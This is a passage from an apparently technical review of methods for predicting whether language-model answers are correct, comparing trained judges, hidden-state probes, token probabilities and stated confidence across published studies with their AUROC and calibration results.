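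A second model can also help without any training. In late 2023, the interfaces to GPT-4 and Claude did not return token probabilities, so *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) substituted those of another, often weaker model. On 9 of 12 question-answering datasets, the second model's probabilities predicted GPT-4's correctness better than GPT-4's stated confidence did. Combining the two was best on all 12. The method works to the extent that the same questions are hard for different models.

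### Adding the text of the answer

An assessor reads only the question, so it gives the same score whatever the target model answers. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, a method that trains a predictor to read both the question and the answer. Its target models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, are now old, but its choice of training target is still of interest.

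A single right-or-wrong grade is a noisy estimate of the probability that a model answers correctly. A model with a 75% chance of correctly answering a certain type of question will still get a grade of 0 on some of those questions. APRICOT therefore converts each question into an embedding, clusters similar questions, and computes the target model's accuracy within each cluster. It trains the predictor to output that accuracy for every question in the cluster.

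Suppose a group has eight questions about football cup winners, and the target model got six right. All eight then have a training target of 0.75, including the two it got wrong. If the predictor outputs $p$ for each of them, the squared error is $(p - 0.75)^2$, which is 0 at $p = 0.75$. With individual grades, the average squared error would be

$$0.75\,(1-p)^2 + 0.25\,p^2 = (p - 0.75)^2 + 0.1875.$$

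The best $p$ is the same, but the loss includes an extra 0.1875 that the predictor can remove only by telling the six right answers from the two wrong ones. With limited data, it may learn to do this by memorising accidental patterns in the training set.

The drawback is that the target contains little information about the individual answer. In a group of eight, changing one answer from right to wrong lowers the target by only 0.125. Small groups preserve more of this information. In a group of three, the smallest the algorithm allowed, the same change lowers the target by 0.33. Ulmer and colleagues found that their predictor performed fairly well with the question alone and better with the answer, particularly when the answer included step-by-step reasoning. Some of this improvement may come from the answer's text making the topic clearer, rather than from the predictor checking whether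 the answer is right.

The predictor was DeBERTaV3, a small language model, fine-tuned on a training set of 12,000 questions. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.83 for Vicuna and 0.72 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for each target's own length-adjusted sequence probability. Its advantage was larger on CoQA, where the target answers questions about a passage. There its AUROC was 0.82 for Vicuna and 0.81 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the sequence probability.

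Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version on individual grades. Its AUROC was lower on TriviaQA (0.81 and 0.65) but about the same on CoQA. Its calibration was worse everywhere, with an ECE of 0.13 to 0.16 against 0.02 to 0.09 for the other version. But they weighted its training examples so that right and wrong answers counted equally in total, which pushes its probabilities towards 50%. This seriously distorts the probabilities for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where 85% of the answers were right. The weighting can't explain the whole difference, because calibration was also worse on CoQA, where the two target models were right about half the time.

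Other researchers query the target model again to get more information. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes linear predictors that use the target's responses to follow-up questions. These predictors often matched or beat methods that read the hidden states. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression to features that need only query access. Both approaches require extra calls to the target model for every answer, whereas APRICOT requires none after training.

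Kapoor and colleagues (2024) used a much larger predictor in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned the language model that had produced the answers, using graded examples to teach it to judge them, and argued that prompting alone is not enough. This approach relies on the model being a good choice to judge its own answers. Xiao and colleagues tested that assumption and then trained one judge on the records of several models.

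### One judge for eight target models

Xiao and colleagues collected answers to MMLU questions from eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (four sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B). The models wrote full responses, averaging 198 tokens, and a judging model graded them against the answer key. Each training example gives the name of the model that answered, the question and the response, then asks whether the response is correct. The grade determines whether the correct reply is "yes" or "no". At test time, the score is the probability that the trained model assigns to "yes". The format is the same as for P(True), but the model giving the score has been trained on past grades.

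They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on this material in two ways. A specific correctness model is trained on one target model's record, about 10,000 examples, while the generalized correctness model is trained on all eight records together. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Calibration depended heavily on the batch size, the number of examples per update. For one specific model, ECE was 0.025 with batches of 16, but 0.146 with batches of 1 and 0.102 with batches of 128.

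The generalized model had a higher AUROC than the specific model for all eight targets, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. It also did better on TriviaQA and on Spider, a test of writing database queries, when Xiao and colleagues trained new versions for those datasets. But each specific model had only an eighth of the training examples. When they let both kinds train until they began to overfit, the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.857 to 0.894 for the specific model and from 0.890 to 0.912 for the generalized one. Nearly half of the original gap therefore came from the amount of training. The rest seems to come from training on other models' answers.

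Llama3-70B's own P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584, while the generalized model reached 0.849 with about a ninth as many parameters. ECE fell from 0.200 to 0.025. A specific model trained only on Llama3-70B's record reached an AUROC of 0.803, so about 0.22 of the AUROC gain comes from training on a graded record at all, and about 0.05 from pooling the records of all eight models. Llama3-70B's baseline is also unusually weak. Qwen3-32B's own P(True) had an AUROC of 0.861, and the generalized model raised it only to 0.877.

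The training data included neither Qwen3-32B nor the small model Phi-3-mini, so they test whether the judge works on a new target model. For Phi-3-mini, the generalized model's AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for a specific model trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.876. An operator who switches to a new model might therefore be able to keep the same judge, at least for similar questions. Changing the questions was a bigger problem. A judge trained on MMLU kept its ranking ability on TriviaQA but lost much of its calibration.

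### Checking the answer and predicting failure

A separate judge model can predict correctness well in two ways. It may be able to answer the question correctly itself, and give a low score to any response that disagrees. Or it may have learned where the target model tends to fail, such as on questions about tax law, and give those responses a low score even if it can't answer the questions. To distinguish the two, Xiao and colleagues withheld parts of the input and trained a new judge each time. The table shows AUROC for judging Llama3.1-8B's answers on MMLU.

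| Input to the judge | Trained on this target only | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A judge that sees only the question has to rely on which questions the target model tends to get wrong. With only the question, the generalized judge scores 0.781, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Other models' records help because models often struggle with the same material. In ten MMLU subjects, the eight models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than 5%.

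Showing the generalized judge the option letter raises its AUROC by 0.071. A letter such as "C" contains no tone or reasoning, so the gain probably comes mostly from the judge comparing the letter with its own knowledge of the subject. A little could come from patterns in the target model's answers, such as choosing one letter too often.

The full response adds another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But their responses also contain explanations, and the working on mathematical questions often runs to more than 1,000 tokens. A judge can use errors in the working as well as a hesitant tone, and this comparison can't show how much each contributes. The difference matters because the target model's tone could change with its next update, but arithmetic errors would still count against an answer.

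Xiao and colleagues also removed the target model's name from the training prompts. In this test, the judge saw only the option letter of each answer, because writing style could have revealed the model. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of the specific model, which was trained only on this target's answers. So most of the ranking ability came from knowledge of the subject and of what language models generally find hard, and very little from knowing which model wrote the answer. Xiao and colleagues caution that the name may matter more on datasets where the judge knows less about the answers.

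An operator can also supply the record in the prompt instead of through training. Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar graded examples for each question and asked an untrained judge for the probability, as a percentage, that the answer was correct. With Qwen3-32B judging Gemma3-27B's answers, the examples raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. They didn't help an 8-billion-parameter judge. The fine-tuned generalized model scored 0.865 on the same target. It took about an eighth of a second per answer, while the prompted judge took 2.6 seconds because it had to write out its reasoning. The prompted version is mainly useful when an operator can't fine-tune the judge.

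### A model judging itself and another model

If a language model has special information about its own reliability, it should predict whether its answers are correct better than another model of similar ability can. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. They fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own MMLU answers were correct and, separately, whether the other model's were. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

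| Target model | Judge | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the judges could read the responses, Qwen was much better at judging Llama's answers than Llama was. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. This would also explain why Qwen judged Llama's answers better than its own. If Qwen answers incorrectly because it has a fact wrong, it will probably rely on the same mistaken fact when it judges the answer, but it often has the facts right where Llama is mistaken.

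Most of this advantage disappears in the question-only column, because there is no answer to check. Llama and Qwen have similar accuracy there, at 77.6% and 78.2% when predicting Llama, and 82.8% and 83.1% when predicting Qwen. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the two models are roughly equal in this setting. But labelling every answer "right" would score about 78.3% and 83.5%, at least as well as either model.

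The AUROC results are compatible with models having a small advantage at predicting their own correctness. Qwen beats Llama by 0.006 at predicting Llama's correctness but by 0.031 at predicting its own. If Qwen were just the better judge, the two margins should be similar. However, the test set has about 3,500 questions, of which Qwen gets fewer than 600 wrong, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.01 and the difference between the margins could be due to chance. Two smaller models show a similar pattern, with Llama3.1-8B beating Qwen2.5-7B by 0.025 at predicting its own correctness and by 0.007 at predicting Qwen's. Models also get many of the same questions right and wrong, which could hide some self-knowledge in averages like these.

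Fine-tuning might also overwrite whatever self-knowledge a model has, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the test without training, using five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters as both judges and targets. Qwen3-8B was the best judge for all five targets, with AUROCs from 0.794 on its own answers to 0.844. Gemma3-4B also did worst on its own answers, at 0.587. Mistral-7B, the exception, judged its own answers best, but its AUROC was only 0.633, and the four other judges all did better on those answers.

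When the judge can read the answer, a more knowledgeable model from another developer is fairly clearly a better choice than the target model, even if models have a small advantage in judging their own answers.

### When the target model is stronger than its judge

That advice doesn't help someone running the strongest model available, because any other judge would be a weaker model. The results for the four sizes of Qwen2.5 give some idea of what happens as the target model improves and the judge stays the same size. The judge is always a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that reads the question and the full response.

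| Target model | AUROC, trained on this target only | AUROC, trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 |

AUROC falls as the target model gets larger. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the judge trained on that target alone scored 0.776, only slightly higher than the 0.763 that Qwen2.5-72B reached from the questions alone. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but it suggests that the smaller judge gained little from reading the larger model's answers. The decline may also be partly due to strong models no longer making the easy mistakes, since those that remain may be harder for any judge to detect.

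Training on all eight records recovered much of the loss. The small generalized judge scored 0.840, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B fine-tuned to judge its own responses (0.838). A broad record can therefore make up for a judge's smaller size, at least across this range. But MMLU mostly tests standard academic knowledge, much of which an 8-billion-parameter model also has, so the result might not hold on problems that the judge cannot follow at all.

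Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models, which score answers without knowing which model wrote them, approach chance performance as their knowledge of the subject approaches zero. A correctness model that lacks this knowledge can still use the target model's history of failures. On MMLU, this history contributes 0.781 to the performance of the generalized judge of Llama3.1-8B.

Zhou and colleagues' assessors show that this part can work even when the assessor is much less capable than the model it assesses. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, answered 84% of their questions correctly. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, reading only the questions, predicted which ones o1 would get right with an AUROC of 0.848, and the ratings-based assessor reached 0.853. The small model learned which kinds of problems o1 fails on without needing to solve them. As with their other results, some of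 that AUROC reflects differences between benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also had few questions hard enough to challenge o1, and the shortage would be worse for the much stronger models now in use.

Question difficulty is also a weak guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Suppose a strong model solves 70% of a certain kind of proof problem. An assessor can learn to output 0.7 for these problems, but it can't identify the wrong 30% from difficulty alone. A judge that can't follow the proofs must rely on surface features, such as hedging or unfinished working, which may be little help in finding errors that the target model also missed.

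All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so a modest grader could reliably label a much stronger target model's answers. Without an answer key, the grader may also be weaker than the target model, and the predictor will learn the grader's mistakes.

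## Whether the model's internals reveal more than an outsider can see

A probe can predict correctness well and still be of no use to someone who already has the question and the answer. It may only have detected that the question is about an obscure footballer, which anyone reading it could see. A harder test is whether the hidden states improve a prediction that already uses everything visible. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

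$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S),$$

where $S$ is the visible information and $H$ the hidden states. The gain can be tiny even when the probe is good. In one of their tests, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.944 by itself, but adding it to the visible information raised the AUROC by only 0.0016, because the visible information already gave 0.989.

The gain also depends on how much the outsider can extract from the text. Anyone with the model's weights could recompute the hidden states by running the same text through the model, so in principle the hidden states contain nothing beyond the weights and the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) therefore uses the concept of usable information, which is what an observer of limited ability, such as a linear classifier, can extract. A second language model extracts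 much more from an answer than a program that counts words, so a large gain over the word counter may disappear when the outsider is a language model.

### Own probes against other models' probes

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a different model's hidden states as the outsider's information. They measured the self-advantage, the gain from predicting a target model's correctness with its own hidden states instead of another model's. Their main experiments used three open models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). Three datasets tested factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

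The researchers graded each target model's answers, then ran only the questions through all three models and saved the last token's hidden state at every fifth layer. For each target, they trained one linear probe on its own hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states, always using the target's grades as labels. They also used an embedding model as an outside source. For the main results, they averaged AUROC over the layers.

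On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states had no general advantage over those of other models. Probes on other models did as well as probes on the target in mathematics, and also on factual questions when the target was Llama or Qwen. Gemma's hidden states did have an advantage in predicting its own correctness on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so they may represent questions better. These results agree with the self-versus-other test by Xiao and colleagues, which found little sign of self-knowledge.

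Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the averages were misleading. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An invented example shows why this agreement matters. Models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each model's hidden states perfectly reveal whether that model will be right. The aim is to predict A's results.

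| Result | Questions | Predicted correctly by a probe on A | Predicted correctly by a probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only A right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only B right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The probe on B predicts whether A will be right with 80% accuracy, although it only detects whether B will be right. The probes differ in accuracy only on the 20 questions where the models disagree, so the gap between them is five times smaller on the full test set than on those questions. Real signals are much weaker than in this example. If the probe on A were only 5 percentage points more accurate on the disagreements, its overall lead would be 1 point, and that lead could disappear if B represented the difficulty of questions slightly better than A.

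Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because B is right on them exactly when A is wrong. A retrained probe on B could learn to reverse B's signal and correctly predict whether A is right on all 20 questions in the example, without any information specific to A.

On the disagreements, each model's own probe beat the outside probes on all three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5%, apparently measured as a share of the gap between the best outside AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The difference in AUROC itself is smaller. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B as a fourth model, the advantages for the original three ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and from 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. On MATH, the outside probes did as well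 as the model's own probe or slightly better.

The results at different depths fit an explanation based on memory. On factual questions, the self-advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and grew from there. The facts a model has memorised depend on its training and may differ between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself, which every model can read.

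Much of the signal that probes pick up is still visible in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, probes on the target model kept about three-quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, and about half on Mintaka. They fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems in which terms such as "savings account" reveal little about how hard the arithmetic is.

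### How much the disagreement test proves

Neither kind of probe is much use on the factual questions among the disagreements. The published differences and percentages imply an average AUROC of roughly 0.48 to 0.56 for the best outside probes and 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own, where chance is 0.5.

The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Because it is trained on all questions, it learns to rely on signs that its own model will succeed, and on the disagreements those signs lead to wrong predictions. In the example, the probe on B gets none of the 20 right, which is worse than guessing. Part of the measured self-advantage may therefore come from the outside probe's reliance on these signs. But the probe can only go wrong in this way if B's hidden states contain something specific to B's success. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific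 information about factual recall, but it probably overstates how much that information helps.

An operator can't restrict a predictor to the disagreements, because identifying them requires knowing which answers are right, so the full test set is a better guide to practical value. On the full set, with Qwen3-32B included, the self-advantage on factual questions ranged from −0.014 to 0.021.

### Adding hidden states to visible information

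Most other studies compare hidden states with features of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes this comparison before the model has written anything. It tests small open models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions that includes obscure facts and events after the models' training. The visible features were the question's words, its subject area, simple measures such as its length, and a difficulty category assigned in advance. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier using these features. It was 3.0 points better on questions about events before the training cutoff and 2.5 points worse on the obscure facts among them. All three differences were within the noise.

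Llama-3.2-3B was an exception. On samples of TriviaQA and PopQA (another set of factual questions) with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its probe beat the visible features by 21 and 25 points. The margin on PopQA was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and only 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

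However, his outsider was a simple classifier with no information about which facts are obscure. Ashuach and colleagues used the hidden states of another language model, a smaller relative of Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, these were as good as Llama-3.1-8B's own hidden states at predicting whether its answers were correct. Some of the 21 to 25 points might disappear in a comparison with that kind of outsider.

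Kazei's probes were better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, beating the visible features by 7.4 points. He suggests this is because the model itself produces the refusal, so its hidden states must encode the refusal at some point, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

Once the model starts writing, an outsider can also read its partial solution. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used synthetic logic puzzles to test a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each solution to predict whether the answer would be correct. The test included only solutions that hadn't stated an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities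 and 0.641 for a classifier based on word counts. But a small language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens reached 0.770.

That tie depended on which answer was graded, because some solutions gave more than one final answer. When Kirin graded the first one instead of the last, the fine-tuned reader fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. He then collected 1,164 harder puzzles and graded first answers from the start. Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle, such as the number of steps in the proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised it to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

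Kirin also compared right and wrong solutions to the same puzzle, so differences in puzzle difficulty can't explain the results. The probe scored the right solution higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 72% for the fine-tuned reader and 75% for the word-count classifier, so on these puzzles the visible text was about as informative as the probe. The wrong solution usually reached its answer sooner. In the pairs where it didn't, the probe did little better than chance, so it may mostly have detected that the model reached its answer early.

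Li and colleagues waited until the answer was complete and gave the outsider the most information. This included the prompt, the answer's text and length, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. They trained one classifier on each type of information and another to combine the scores, then added a probe's score to the combination. In one task, the model had to give the identifier of a software weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

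| Target model and task | Visible information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The gains on identifiers are small partly because there was little room for improvement. They close 14% of the gap to a perfect score for both models, compared with 24% for Llama and 16% for the other model on multiple choice. The 24% is too high because the visible text for that task initially included only the chosen option, and Llama usually wrote an explanation as well. Including the full response reduced Llama's gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which is about 17% of the remaining gap.

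These gains are still upper estimates of the advantage over a well-equipped outsider. The text classifiers used counts of words and short character strings, and learned from only about 1,750 multiple-choice questions. They couldn't check an answer against knowledge of cybersecurity, as a correctness model could. The target model's hidden states may have contained some of that knowledge, so part of the gain could come from subject knowledge rather than from information private to the target model.

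Villuri and colleagues also found that features of the visible text can predict correctness better than a probe on the hidden states. When Qwen3-4B wrote conclusions to logical arguments, ten features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947 on new kinds of argument, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The model's failures were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text.

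### Whether hidden states restate the output

A model's output includes its token probabilities, which can distinguish between cases that get the same written answer. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. The difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The scores were all shifted towards "YES", and moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

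A probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.964, a lead of 0.076. For Qwen3-8B, the probe led by 0.008 (0.989 against 0.980), so on this task the larger model's hidden states offered almost nothing beyond its token probabilities. The tasks were synthetic, and the lead may be larger when a model can only partly do the task. On short routes across a grid, where Qwen3-0.6B had to check the final position, the probe led by 0.118.

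Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, using 12 open models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions, used it to judge the options in four multiple-choice benchmarks, and compared the results with the model's output.

On three benchmarks of general knowledge and science (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the direction mostly reproduced the model's choice. For every model on every benchmark, it scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best method using the probabilities of the option letters. Too few labels can't fully explain this, since a gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points remained with 200 questions. Logistic regression did no better than the difference of means. The direction usually beat a method that scores the text of each option by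 its probability, so a comparison with only that weaker method would have made the hidden states look more informative.

TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B. A direction computed from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy, and it also worked on plain true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from information about whether the answer's text is true, and that the outputs of larger models come to match it. If so, the hidden states contained information that the smaller models' outputs lacked, but another model might well detect it by reading the same answer.

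Combining the two sources might still improve predictions on the knowledge benchmarks, because a weaker predictor can correct some of a stronger one's mistakes. On the identifier task, Li and colleagues' probes predicted less well than the visible information, but adding them to it still improved predictions slightly. Armstrong and colleagues' comparison mainly shows that an operator who has the letter probabilities shouldn't replace them with a simple probe.

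### Reading the answer with another model

An outsider who can't access the target model's hidden states can run the target's answer through an open model and read that model's hidden states instead. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested how well this detects invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They used five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each both to generate answers and to check them. Each detector combined a linear probe with a small set of weights added to the model. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when a model checked another model's text than when it checked its own.

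*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used the same idea to detect claims that the documents supplied with a question don't support. The probes used the hidden states of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to check answers from six other models, including the closed GPT-4. AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, and leaving one of those six models out of the training data lowered it by about 0.02. Checking an answer against supplied documents requires less knowledge than checking it against the world, so the results may not carry over to questions without documents.

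In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiment, hidden states were also very useful without coming from the model that wrote the answer. When the researchers prompted the 3-billion-parameter reader to say whether an answer was unsupported, the probability it gave to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.661. The probe on the same reader's hidden states scored 0.879.

An external model may not need to be larger than the model it judges. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find the tokens where errors began in answers from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The smaller model matched or slightly beat Mistral's own hidden states with some classifiers but did worse with others. The test contained only 57 such tokens and used a single training run, so it is weak evidence either way.

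### The value of access to the weights

Hidden states probably contain some information about correctness that is private to the target model, at least for factual recall. If that part were large, customers of closed models would always have worse predictors than the developer. But the gains from using hidden states shrink as outsiders get better tools. An operator who has token probabilities and a capable open model to read the answers might lose a few hundredths of AUROC by not having the hidden states.

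An operator who already has the weights still has good reasons to use a probe, since it needs no second language model and can give a score before the answer is finished. Whether the interface returns token probabilities matters more to someone choosing between closed models, since these may supply much of the information a probe would.

This conclusion is less certain for the strongest models. Obeso and colleagues found that every reader did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the readers lacked the knowledge to verify it. If so, a frontier model's own hidden states might be the only ones that contain the relevant knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues found some evidence against a large effect. On the full sets of factual questions, hidden states from models about a quarter the size of Qwen3-32B predicted its success slightly better than its own hidden states did. But those probes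 read only the questions, and judging a finished answer takes more knowledge.

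## How probes compare with the confidence the model states

A customer who can't read a model's hidden states can still get a confidence estimate by prompting it to state its confidence. A probe is therefore worth building only if it predicts correctness better than that stated confidence.

### Asking for a number

Researchers usually ask for the answer and a confidence score together, in a fixed format. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) prompted models for an option letter and a whole-number score, which a program extracted from the reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, had models reason about a future event before giving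 an answer and a probability. They explained the Brier score in the prompt and told the model to maximise its reward under it.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models to estimate their chance of success before they answered and again afterwards. The later estimates were better calibrated and ranked answers better in nearly every setting, although the improvement was generally modest. It was largest in mathematics, where the working contains information that isn't in the question.

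The way a model is asked for its confidence can change which questions it appears most confident about. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) for their confidence in three ways. One prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The third offered a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in a similar order. The rank correlations between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the minimum of 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set in advance.

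One reason is that the numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. The models' choices were also inconsistent with these numbers. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so answering is better than passing when $p$ is above two-thirds. But the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Either the number did not reflect a 90% chance of success, or the models failed to apply the scoring rule, which is plausible for models of this size.

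### What the number tracks

Kim and Kang tested how much a model's stated probability depends on whether the answer is right. They filled in the answer themselves and let the model complete only the probability. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from four datasets. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The reference answer received more confidence in only about a third of pairs, while the wrong answer received more in 22% and the two tied in 46%. The models did give low confidence to answers that made no sense, with answers taken from unrelated questions receiving 0.18 on average.

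Ignorance partly explains why the models' stated confidence differs so little between right and plausible wrong answers. A model that doesn't know which of two footballers scored a goal has no basis for preferring the right one, and the comparison used only questions that another model had failed. But ignorance can't explain the effect of wording. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer, and the models gave 0.114 more confidence to the standard form than to the first listed alternative, although both were correct. That is twice the difference between right and plausible wrong answers. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so stated confidence seems to rise when the phrasing is familiar to the model.

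A model's stated confidence may also reflect its tendency to commit to an answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kumaran (2026) in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Experiments by Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a model's stated confidence depends mostly on the question. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, for a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The share of its ten answers to a question that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but its stated confidence stayed near 50%. They also made a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer immediately, without reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90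 across questions. The reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which makes this similarity less of a fault.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities better predict whether an answer is correct. Kim and Kang found that the result can depend on what text precedes the answer when researchers compute its probability. They changed only that text and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed.

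The model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. When Kim and Kang placed the answer after the bare question, the token probabilities scored 0.568, which was 0.134 lower. When they used the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the token probabilities scored 0.757, which was 0.055 higher than stated confidence. The token probabilities ranked answers better with the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, stated confidence did better than the token probabilities with the bare question but worse with the original prompt, and both differences were too large to be noise.

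A likely explanation is that a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is improbable even when it is right. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the original prompt. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess removed stated confidence's lead, which supports this explanation.

The ECE comparison was just as unstable. The gap changed by 0.287 on average between the two prompts, about as much as the original gap of 0.304, and the method with the lower ECE again changed in eight combinations. Token scores were mostly below the model's accuracy after the bare question and always above it in the original prompt. Which prompt gave better calibration therefore depended partly on the model's accuracy.

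Operators who have token probabilities should read them in the prompt they actually use, where the probabilities had a small advantage in ranking. The same sensitivity to the prompt appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when models chose from listed options. Kim and Kang did not test models that reason before answering.

### Probes and stated confidence on familiar data

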